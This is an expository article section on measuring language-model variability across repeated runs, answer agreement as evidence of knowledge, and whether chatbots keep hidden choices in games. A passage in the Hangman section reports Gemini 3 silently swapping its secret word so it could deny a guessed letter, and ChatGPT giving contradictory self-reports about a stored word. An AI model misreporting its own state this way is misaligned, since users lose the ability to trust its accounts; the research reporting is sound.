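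The 400 answers in the example are also not independent, because four answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this. In March and April 2026 they had 16 models solve 99 recent programming problems five times each, with a requested temperature of 0.3 for most models. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent made the confidence interval, the range usually drawn as an error bar, about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For predicting a rerun of the same 99 problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as it should have been, because the difficulty of those problems would not change. With correct intervals for new problems, Zhou and colleagues could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in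 the ranking.

Repeats did little to improve precision in Zhou and colleagues' programming test. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the one that varied most, compared with 42% in Miller's example. The gain was smaller because few problems in the programming test had intermediate success rates. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues note that repeats could help more on a test with more problems of medium difficulty, and they leave open how much repeats would help at higher temperatures. They still recommend two or three runs, because a single run cannot show how much of the variation comes from the draws.

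Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation between draws is usually larger than variation between questions. This seems to contradict the result above, but Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. A hard question lowers both models' scores, so much of its effect disappears when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The models' draws are independent, so their variation does not cancel. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the researcher compares only total scores, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many draws per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

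Questions can also depend on one another. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 when treating the questions as independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, attributes this threefold difference to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller's figure comes from different questions about the same passage. When *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

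### Steady totals and changing answers

A model's total score can stay almost constant from run to run while many of its answers change. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. Between any two runs, about 210 answers change from right to wrong and about 210 from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancel, so the total score has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points even though about 42% of the results differ.

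Pinhanez and colleagues observed this pattern in small open-weight models. They put the four-option questions of MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, to each model ten times at each of three temperatures. In most runs the models could write only three tokens, enough for the letter of an answer but not for any reasoning. These are some of their results at the lowest and highest temperatures:

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs | Questions with at least nine identical answers |
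|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 0.3 | 48.5% | 0.2 points | 74% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 1.0 | 46.5% | 0.3 points | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% |

At temperature 1, the total score of deepseek-llm-7b varied by only a fraction of a point over ten runs, which would suggest that the model was very stable, yet it answered only a third of the questions consistently. Pinhanez and colleagues found that models with 2 to 8 billion weights typically answered between 50% and 80% of the questions consistently at low temperatures. The larger models they tested were much more consistent. Some consistent answers were wrong. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 22% of all the questions consistently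 but incorrectly.

Newer commercial models also get similar total scores when they answer the same questions repeatedly. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a method of organising software teams. Each model answered the full set five times with each of three prompts. The standard deviation of total accuracy ranged from 0.100 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.583 points for GPT-5 mini.

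These standard deviations give a rough estimate of how many results changed. If answers to different questions vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.100 points means that about two of the 993 questions change between right and wrong from one run to the next. At 0.583 points, the number is about 67, or 7% of the test. A change from one wrong answer to another does not affect the score, so this method does not count it.

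An estimate of the variation between draws is very uncertain when it rests on only five totals. Wang simulated a test of 100 questions with five runs and estimated this variation both from the spread of the five totals and from the results on each question. The estimates based on totals had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual questions. A researcher who keeps the result for every question can therefore estimate the variation much more precisely from the same runs.

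Vilar and colleagues measured the total scores of much stronger models on a different test, so the Scrum results do not show that the small models in the earlier study were unusually unstable. High accuracy also limits how much results can change from one run to the next. A model that averages 97%, as Gemini 3 Flash did with two of the prompts, can switch between right and wrong on at most about 6% of the questions, on average.

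### Repeating open-ended work

Many people use chatbots for work that has no answer key, such as summarising a large set of documents. Bagal and colleagues gave eight models customer-support feedback and asked for the main reasons customers wrote in, their main problems and the features they most wanted. Each model received the same records and question ten times, and each time it returned a list of themes with a count for each.

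To compare two lists, the researchers used an embedding model to match themes with similar names, allowing each theme only one match. They then calculated the theme churn. If the lists contain K₁ and K₂ themes and M pairs match, it is

$$\text{theme churn} = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

Churn is 0 when every theme has a match and 1 when none does. Two lists of five themes with two matches have a churn of 0.6.

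With 100 records, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an average churn of 0.616 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.706. Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest of the eight models, but on average more than half of its themes had no match in another run. A manager who asked for the five main complaints on Monday and again on Tuesday could get two rather different lists from the same feedback.

The values depend heavily on how similar two names must be to count as a match. The researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.82. In a second set of runs on the 100 records, Claude Fable 5's churn was 0.552 at that threshold, 0.357 at 0.76 and 0.812 at 0.90. Some of the churn may therefore come from the same complaint being given different names.

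Churn also rose with the number of feedback records, from 0.552 with 100 to 0.623 with 1,000 and 0.726 with 5,000. This trend is uncertain because the 95% intervals for 100 and 1,000 records overlap, and the figure for 5,000 comes from only three valid runs per question, with an interval from 0.197 to 1.000.

Bagal and colleagues also measured whether the matched themes kept the same order. Claude Fable 5 had a rank instability of zero in the first set of runs, meaning that its matched themes stayed in the same order. The measure is undefined when fewer than two themes match. It also leaves out every theme without a match, so a model can replace most of its list and still get a perfect score if the remaining themes keep their order.

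The study compares the models with a system that assigns the records to stored themes in advance and answers questions from those labels. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, churn was 0.104 for this system and 0.765 for the model working directly from the feedback. Bagal and colleagues call it a production system, so they probably have a stake in it, but the paper includes no affiliations or statement of interests to confirm this. The system also has an advantage because the names of its stored themes stay the same from run to run. The researchers acknowledge that rebuilding the set of themes could produce a different one, and they did not test whether the steadier lists were more accurate.

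In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from official guidelines and support each claim with an exact quotation. They ran the test three times, each time measuring the share of claims that the quotations fully supported. Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7%. The main results come from the first round alone, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 73.5% to 72.0%. In the other two rounds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led by 9.5 and 5.1 points.

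These differences may not come only from the answers, because a language model picked out the claims and judged the quotations afresh in each round. Ten of the fourteen models scored lowest in the first round. If the rounds differed only by chance, about five models would do so, and ten or more would do so roughly once in 250 tries. Part of the change may come from something that affected most of the models at once, such as a shift in how the judge graded. Zhang and colleagues could test this by having the judge grade the answers from one round three times.

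## What agreement between answers says about knowledge

A user who gets the same answer ten times may take this as evidence that the chatbot knows the answer. On this reasoning, a model that knows a fact will state it almost every time, while a model that is guessing will give different answers because nothing it has learned favours one guess over the others. The argument applies to questions with a correct answer, not to questions of opinion.

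How strong this evidence is depends on how models behave when they are right and when they are wrong. Let p be the share of questions on which a model's usual answer is right. Let r be the chance that all the draws agree on such a question, and w the chance that they all agree when the usual answer is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a unanimous answer is right with probability

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{unanimous}) = \frac{rp}{rp + w(1-p)}$$

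Suppose there is a 60% chance that the model knows the fact (p = 0.6) and, if it does, an 80% chance that it gives the right answer every time (r = 0.8). If the chance that it repeats the same wrong answer when it doesn't know the fact is only 5% (w = 0.05), a unanimous answer is right 96% of the time. If w is 0.5, a unanimous answer is right 71% of the time, not much better than the 60% the user could have assumed before asking again. r matters more when answers vary, because if models often fail to state facts they have learned, varying answers don't show that a model lacks the fact.

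### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and three colleagues at Oxford turned this argument into a method for detecting errors. As Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe it, the method has three steps. The researcher first draws several answers to the same question. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together if the question asked for the capital of France. Finally, the researcher computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

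$$SE = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

In the simplest version, p_g is the share of draws that fall in group g. Another version uses the model's token probabilities instead of counting draws, and the two perform about equally well. The counting version works even on commercial chatbots that do not provide token probabilities.

One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D instead. Suppose the model answers ten times, giving G12C six times, G12D three times and an unrelated protein once. The semantic entropy is then −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. If entropy were calculated from exact wording instead of meaning, ten differently worded answers would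 give 2.30 even if they all agreed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, drawing ten answers per question. They measured detection by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, so these models' answers tended to vary more in meaning when they were wrong than when they were right. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

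For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it would answer, drew three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method also detected false claims better than asking the model to check them.

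The grouping step can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one draw and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply as doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, errors that are arbitrary and change with the random seed. They say the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

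### Majority voting and answer frequency

The same idea can be used to choose an answer. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer, even if it falls short of a majority.

Voting helps most when the wrong answers are spread out. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and a researcher takes the most common of nine answers. If the wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 93% of the time. If the wrong answers are all the same, the right answer needs at least five of the nine votes and wins only 27% of the time, which is worse than the 40% expected from a single answer.

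This can happen on real tests. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an experiment by Bahuguna on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model tested and 66% for the other.

Voting picks the most frequent answer, but the share of responses that gave it indicates how far to trust it only if that share matches the answer's chance of being right. OpenAI tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The researchers asked each model each question 100 times at temperature 1 and took the most frequent answer. If frequency is well calibrated, answers that appear in 70 of 100 responses are right 70% of the time.

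For all four models compared, more frequent answers were more often right. The match was closest for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, whose answer frequencies roughly equaled its accuracy. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. To measure frequency, the researchers grouped answers by matching their text, so differently worded versions of one answer may have counted as separate answers. This would lower the measured frequencies and could make an overconfident model look better calibrated than it was.

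### Wrong answers that repeat

These results are averages over many questions, and a model can still give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took a model's greedy answer and 15 more answers sampled at temperature 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 were wrong and meant the same thing.

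Researchers counted self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that changed when the question was asked again, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to be ones that asking again cannot reveal.

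Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing methods could separate right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions:

| Method | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
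| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. All the draws agree on these errors, so their entropy is close to zero, like that of a well-known fact. The drop in the other methods is more informative because they do not compare repeated answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes the text. Its lower score suggests that the hidden states for repeated errors are also more like those for right answers.

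The method in the last row, which Tan and colleagues propose, gives the answer to a second model and trains another probe on that model's hidden states. It relies on different models tending to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of the gain may come from extra knowledge in the second model, which is often larger. But in a separate test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, even second models with 3 billion weights raised the score from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845. A user can't train probes on a commercial chatbot, but putting the question to another company's chatbot is probably a better check than asking the first one again.

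Repeated errors were also common in a larger commercial model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, on questions from GPQA. In 77% of the recorded cases, at least 80% of the sampled answers agreed, and in 48% of these high-agreement cases the majority answer was wrong. Agreement predicted correctness in all twelve combinations of model and test, but only weakly. The relationship was weakest for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where average agreement was highest.

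Althoubi notes that students on a graduate course ran the tests without recording the exact model versions, and that some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. A model that tends to choose the second option can give the same letter fifty times, whatever the question. Shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

The small models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested fall between these extremes. Their figures for Llama-3-8B-instruct at temperature 0.3 imply that a consistent answer was right about 72% of the time, compared with 64.5% for its answers overall. Consistent answers were therefore more likely to be correct, but by less than eight percentage points.

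### The effect of reasoning

Most of these models wrote little or no reasoning before answering. We usually learn little about the effect of reasoning by comparing them with reasoning models, because the two groups also differ in size, training data and training method. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open-weight models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. He tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion weights, on five sets of maths, science and general academic problems. Each model answered every problem eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, always at temperature 0.6.

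To measure whether errors scatter, he calculated pairwise agreement among the wrong draws alone. If n draws on a problem are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was switched on in all ten comparisons (two models on five tests). On a set of 500 maths problems, C rose from 0.379 without reasoning to 0.509 with it for the smaller model, and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger. The smaller model gave 522 distinct answers to these problems without reasoning and 339 with it.

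Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so it may get different problems wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. One comparison had too few such problems, but the other nine all still showed an increase, with a median of 0.124. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the main evidence is that they are all in the same direction.

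Even without reasoning, wrong answers matched each other more often than the simple argument predicts. If a model guessed evenly among the wrong options, two wrong answers to the same question would match a third of the time on GPQA-Diamond, which has three wrong options per question, and a ninth of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has nine. With reasoning off, the smaller Qwen3 model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time on GPQA-Diamond and 60% on MMLU-Pro. With reasoning on, the rates were 77% and 75%.

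Agreement is not necessarily worse evidence in a reasoning model. In the formula at the start of this section, reasoning can raise w, the chance that a wrong answer repeats, but it also raises p, the share of questions on which the model's usual answer is right. The Qwen3 models got fewer than half their draws right on an average of 37% of the problems without reasoning and 14% with it. The two effects roughly cancelled out for majority voting on the 500 maths problems. Across the eight models in the wider study, a vote over eight draws closed about a quarter of the gap between single-draw accuracy and a perfect score, whether or not the models reasoned.

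Althoubi also tried giving more weight to sampled responses that seemed more confident, for example because the model had assigned their tokens higher probabilities. None of the 280 combinations of method, test and model reliably beat a plain majority vote. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, high token probabilities in the answer were associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on.

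These results are compatible with OpenAI's result for o1-preview, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still make errors that repeat, if those errors are rare enough. The tests also differ, since SimpleQA covers obscure facts while most of Althoubi's problems require calculation or inference. His largest models had 32 billion weights.

### An economics exam taken five times

*Wrong and More Confident* tested agreement on problems that none of the models could have seen before in that form. In this 2026 experiment, 38 models answered 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single verified answer. A second version of each problem added an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, that left the answer unchanged. Each model answered every version five times at a requested temperature of 0, both with and without a request to explain the answer.

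The experiment scored consistency as (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times the answer changed from one run to the next. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the results were as follows:

| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 62.2% | 0.878 |
| With the irrelevant passage | 49.1% | 0.869 |

Accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, while consistency barely changed. A score of about 0.87 means that the answer changed between consecutive runs about one time in six, with or without the passage. Someone who judged the answers only by how often they agreed could not have told that many more of them were now wrong. Reading the written explanations would have helped little, because the answer followed from the reasoning shown in 86% of replies without the passage and 85% with it.

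The average combines opposite results from different kinds of model. The passage lowered consistency by 0.015 in the 17 models that reason by default, but raised it by about 0.017 in the five with no reasoning mode. The paper concludes that a model without reasoning repeats the same wrong answer, while a reasoning model switches between answers.

That seems to contradict Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes errors repeat more often. However, the economics experiment compared different models and measured changes in all answers, right or wrong, whereas Althoubi compared wrong answers from the same weights. Temperature could also explain the difference, because some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's, ignore a requested temperature of 0. If the irrelevant passage makes two answers almost equally likely, a model that samples will switch between them more often, while greedy decoding will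 keep producing the slightly likelier one. The effects are also small, and only five models had no reasoning mode.

As a measure of confidence, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. These ratings were only weakly related to success. On the original problems, accuracy was 67% in the quarter of cases rated easiest, 68% in the next, 59% in the third and 38% in the quarter rated hardest. The models could pick out the hardest problems but did not distinguish well among the rest.

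The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy more on problems that the models had rated easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arose because 42% of the combinations of model and problem in the hardest quarter had no correct answers even without the passage, so their accuracy could not fall. The pattern weakened when the analysis left such cases out.

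The models also rated problems as 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale when the passage was included, but this could be chance (p = 0.071). The evidence for "more confident" in the title is therefore weaker than the evidence for the fall in accuracy. The models also rated difficulty before solving each problem, which is not the same as rating their confidence in a particular answer.

### Facts a model has learned but seldom states

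The argument also depends on a model usually stating the facts it knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing the answers a model gives with how it ranks possible answers internally. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and three open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They drew 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 and added the correct answer from their data if it was not among them.

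They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Some of their scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of replying "correct" when shown it. The internal method used a linear probe on the model's hidden states.

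One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The researchers show these scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
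| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranks three of the pairs correctly, while the probe ranks all eight correctly. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 draws. A user who asked this question repeatedly would have seen "BMW" most of the time and concluded that the model had the fact wrong.

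Across all the questions, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

For many questions, the correct answer also appeared in only a few of the draws. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, while at least one of the 1,000 draws was right on about 44%. A majority vote over the draws raised accuracy only to 22.0%. Gekhman and colleagues caution that some of the rare correct answers may be lucky guesses.

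One objection to probes is that they are trained on questions with known answers, so they may learn something that the model does not use or does not contain. A high score would then measure what a researcher can extract with labelled examples rather than the model's knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this. To keep the probe from simply memorising the test facts, they removed test questions from the training data and, for questions about spouses, made sure that a person asked about in one set was not an answer in the other. They trained the probe on right and wrong answers to the same question, choosing questions the model had answered correctly, so that it would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones and not just recognise easy questions. A probe trained on half as many questions performed almost as well.

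These precautions do not rule out every shortcut. The correct answers used for training came from greedy decoding and exactly matched the reference answers, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which produces more unusual text. The probe might therefore have learned to prefer answers that look like neat database entries. The Volvo example suggests this is not a complete explanation, since the probe gave "BMW" one of its lowest scores. The probe ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", first, but scored it below 0.5, so on its own it would have classed that answer as probably wrong.

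Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did not use probes. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original text up to the point where the answer appeared. They counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights, if the model supplied the answer in more than half of eight draws, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. They then asked four questions about the fact without the text, two for the original answer and two in reverse. For example, a model might say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at that club. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it answered each question correctly in more than half the draws.

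By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. When allowed to reason, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge found with probes may consist of facts like these, which a model can state in the right context.

The Wikipedia text might also help a model work out an answer it has not stored. To reduce this risk, the researchers chose answers that were hard to guess and did not let the models reason during the encoding test. They also counted a fact as known only if the model could answer questions about it in both directions, so the 25–33% includes some facts that a model would always get right when asked the usual way.

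Two other papers from 2026 suggest that a model can store a fact without reliably stating it. *Thinking to Recall* found that reasoning raised pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, even when k was large. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that models almost never gave without it. The paper attributes this partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that the model generates while reasoning, which help it reach the right one. False facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

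In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), further training that rewarded a model's own rare correct answers made the model state the facts much more reliably. The paper attributes this to better access to knowledge the model already had. It argues that a wrong answer under greedy decoding therefore does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

### What a stable or unstable answer supports

A researcher with an answer key can tell which of the following four cases applies, but a user without one can see only whether the answers agree. "Correct" and "incorrect" refer to the most common answer.

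| Repeated answers | Most common answer | What one can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Correct | The model reliably gives the right answer to this question in this context. | It may fail if the wording changes or the question is reversed. On a multiple-choice test, the position of the option may have helped. |
| Stable | Incorrect | The model has a strong tendency towards this error, and asking again is unlikely to reveal it. | The model may still have stored the right answer and give it in another context or after reasoning. |
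| Unstable | Correct | The model favours the right answer, but a single reply is unreliable. A majority vote will probably help. | The model may recall the fact unreliably, or it may be guessing with some success. |
| Unstable | Incorrect | The model's answer to this question is unreliable, and a majority vote will probably be wrong. | The model may lack the fact or may have stored it without being able to recall it reliably. |

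## Whether there is an answer before one is drawn

A factual question has a right answer whether or not a chatbot can recall it. Users also ask a chatbot which object it is thinking of, what it thinks of the death penalty, which of two poems it prefers and why it gave an earlier reply. Nothing outside the model settles these questions, so a reply can be true only if something in the model makes it true, such as an object it has picked or a lasting tendency to favour one side. If the model has nothing of this kind, there is no answer until it generates a reply.

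### The game of twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make their case with a parlour game. The user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes/no questions about it. After a while the user gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. The user regenerates that reply, and the chatbot sometimes names a quite different object that fits them equally well. From there the argument runs as follows:

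1. After the same conversation, repeated reveals name different objects, each of which fits the earlier replies.
2. If the model had committed to one object at the start, every reveal would name that object.
3. So the model never committed to an object. It produced each reply to fit the ones before it.
4. The character a chatbot plays is like the object. The conversation rules some characters out without picking one.
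5. So the model has not committed to one character either. It keeps many in play and narrows the range as the conversation goes on.

The second step would fail for a person, who might forget the object, lie about it or change it between two reveals. Regeneration removes these possibilities because the model computes the same internal values from the same text, apart from rounding. Anything that could have stored the object is therefore the same for both reveals, so if the reveals differ, the difference must come from the draw.

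Rounding aside, chance enters a reply only when the decoder draws a token. When a model writes "I've thought of an object," the decoder has drawn only those words, so the model cannot also have picked an object at random without naming it. If it has picked one, the weights and the text determine which, and the choice would be the same every time the same text came up.

A changed reveal rules out a firm commitment to one object, but the model may still lean strongly towards one. For example, if a model names an elephant in 90% of reveals and other things in the rest, two reveals will sometimes differ.

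### Where a choice could be kept

Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue or in coded form in the visible conversation. Whether it commits to an object therefore depends on what the context contains.

If the chatbot writes the object openly in the transcript, it can use it in every later reply, but its replies may still be inconsistent. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o choose a secret object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 games. When the researchers named an object for it at every step, the share rose to 21%. When the prompt included the correct rankings of all the objects, naming the object raised the share from 3% to 27.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude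 that the missing object was the main problem. But even with both the object and the rankings, the model contradicted itself in nearly three-quarters of the games, so contradictions in a long game are poor evidence that it had chosen nothing.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model working only from the public transcript cannot keep a secret word. Suppose the pattern so far is "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "game", and the player asks for a K. The host must say yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "game". The transcript is the same in both cases, so the model gives the same probabilities for its reply and cannot be right in both.

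The proof assumes that either word could be the secret given the same transcript. A model that always chose "cake" after a given opening could play perfectly from the transcript alone, and the player would still have to guess. The proof therefore rules out a secret that varies from game to game, as a human host's would, but not a fixed default.

Baldelli and colleagues had each of four open-weight reasoning models host 50 games. After four turns, they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, the player asked for the secret word. In each of five others, the player asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. One of the five candidates was the word the model gave in the first branch. A game counted as consistent only if the model confirmed that word and rejected the other four.

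| Consistent games of Hangman | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden working discarded after each turn | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All hidden working kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Short private notes kept and rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The high scores in the lower rows show that the test can detect a choice when there is one. When its working was discarded, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in the same game.

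In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness, as it might to give a medical student practice. Consistency was between 2% and 26% without the hidden working and between 16% and 82% with it. Qwen3 32B often named the illness in its visible replies. The researchers counted this as a failure because it gave the secret away, but it doesn't show that the model hadn't committed to an illness.

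Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman through three companies' own chat interfaces on 25 November 2025. Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its reasoning, which showed it picking GALAXY in the first turn. When the player guessed A, it used the word JUNGLE instead and replied that there was no A. Both words have six letters, so the player saw nothing wrong.

The same demonstration shows that a chatbot's reports about itself may be poor evidence of its actual state. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, first wrote that it was thinking of a secret word. When the player later asked it to be honest and admit it if no word was visible in the conversation, it replied that it had no word stored anywhere. The second report was correct, but the player's request had suggested that answer, so it is weak evidence that the model could inspect its own state.

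### Looking for an unwritten choice

Huang and colleagues also tested for a silent choice without asking for a reveal. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, put a fixed acknowledgement into the transcript, and then asked about one number. They ran 200 separate trials for each number. If a model holds one number and answers truthfully, its probabilities of answering "yes" must add up to 1, however often it picks each number:

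$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1$$

The sum was below 0.05 for eleven of the models. They answered "no" to almost every number, including whichever one they were supposed to have in mind. Three models came within 0.2 of the correct total of 1, but that does not prove they had chosen a number, because a model that answers "yes" to every number 10% of the time also gets a sum of 1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 on this test, but 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

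That version of GPT-4o favoured 7, answering "yes" to it in 60.5% of trials at temperature 1 and 89.5% at temperature 0.1. People asked for a number also tend to say seven, so the preference may come from human writing. A model can return to a default like this without storing anything. The test used fixed text for the acknowledgement, so reasoning models had no chance to pick a number in their hidden working beforehand.

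A convincing answer at the end also does not show that the model made a choice at the beginning. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, the model had to think of four numbers and silently follow a series of operations, as in a card trick, that leaves one number equal to another set aside earlier. Of the eleven models scored without written working, nine got a match in under 6% of trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got a match in all 150, but it could have made up four numbers when the user asked for the result and worked through the whole trick then.

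Replies are only indirect evidence, but researchers can also examine the values a model computes as it runs. According to *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, models represent a concept more strongly when prompted to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence than when prompted not to. This held for 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion weights. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) studies internal patterns that a model can put into words, which the company calls the J-space. Anthropic reports that once the pattern for France is active in Claude, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

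Models can therefore hold content that they do not write. But in the thinking test, the prompt names the concept, so the model can rebuild it from the text at every step. It can't do this with a secret object, because the text doesn't name it.

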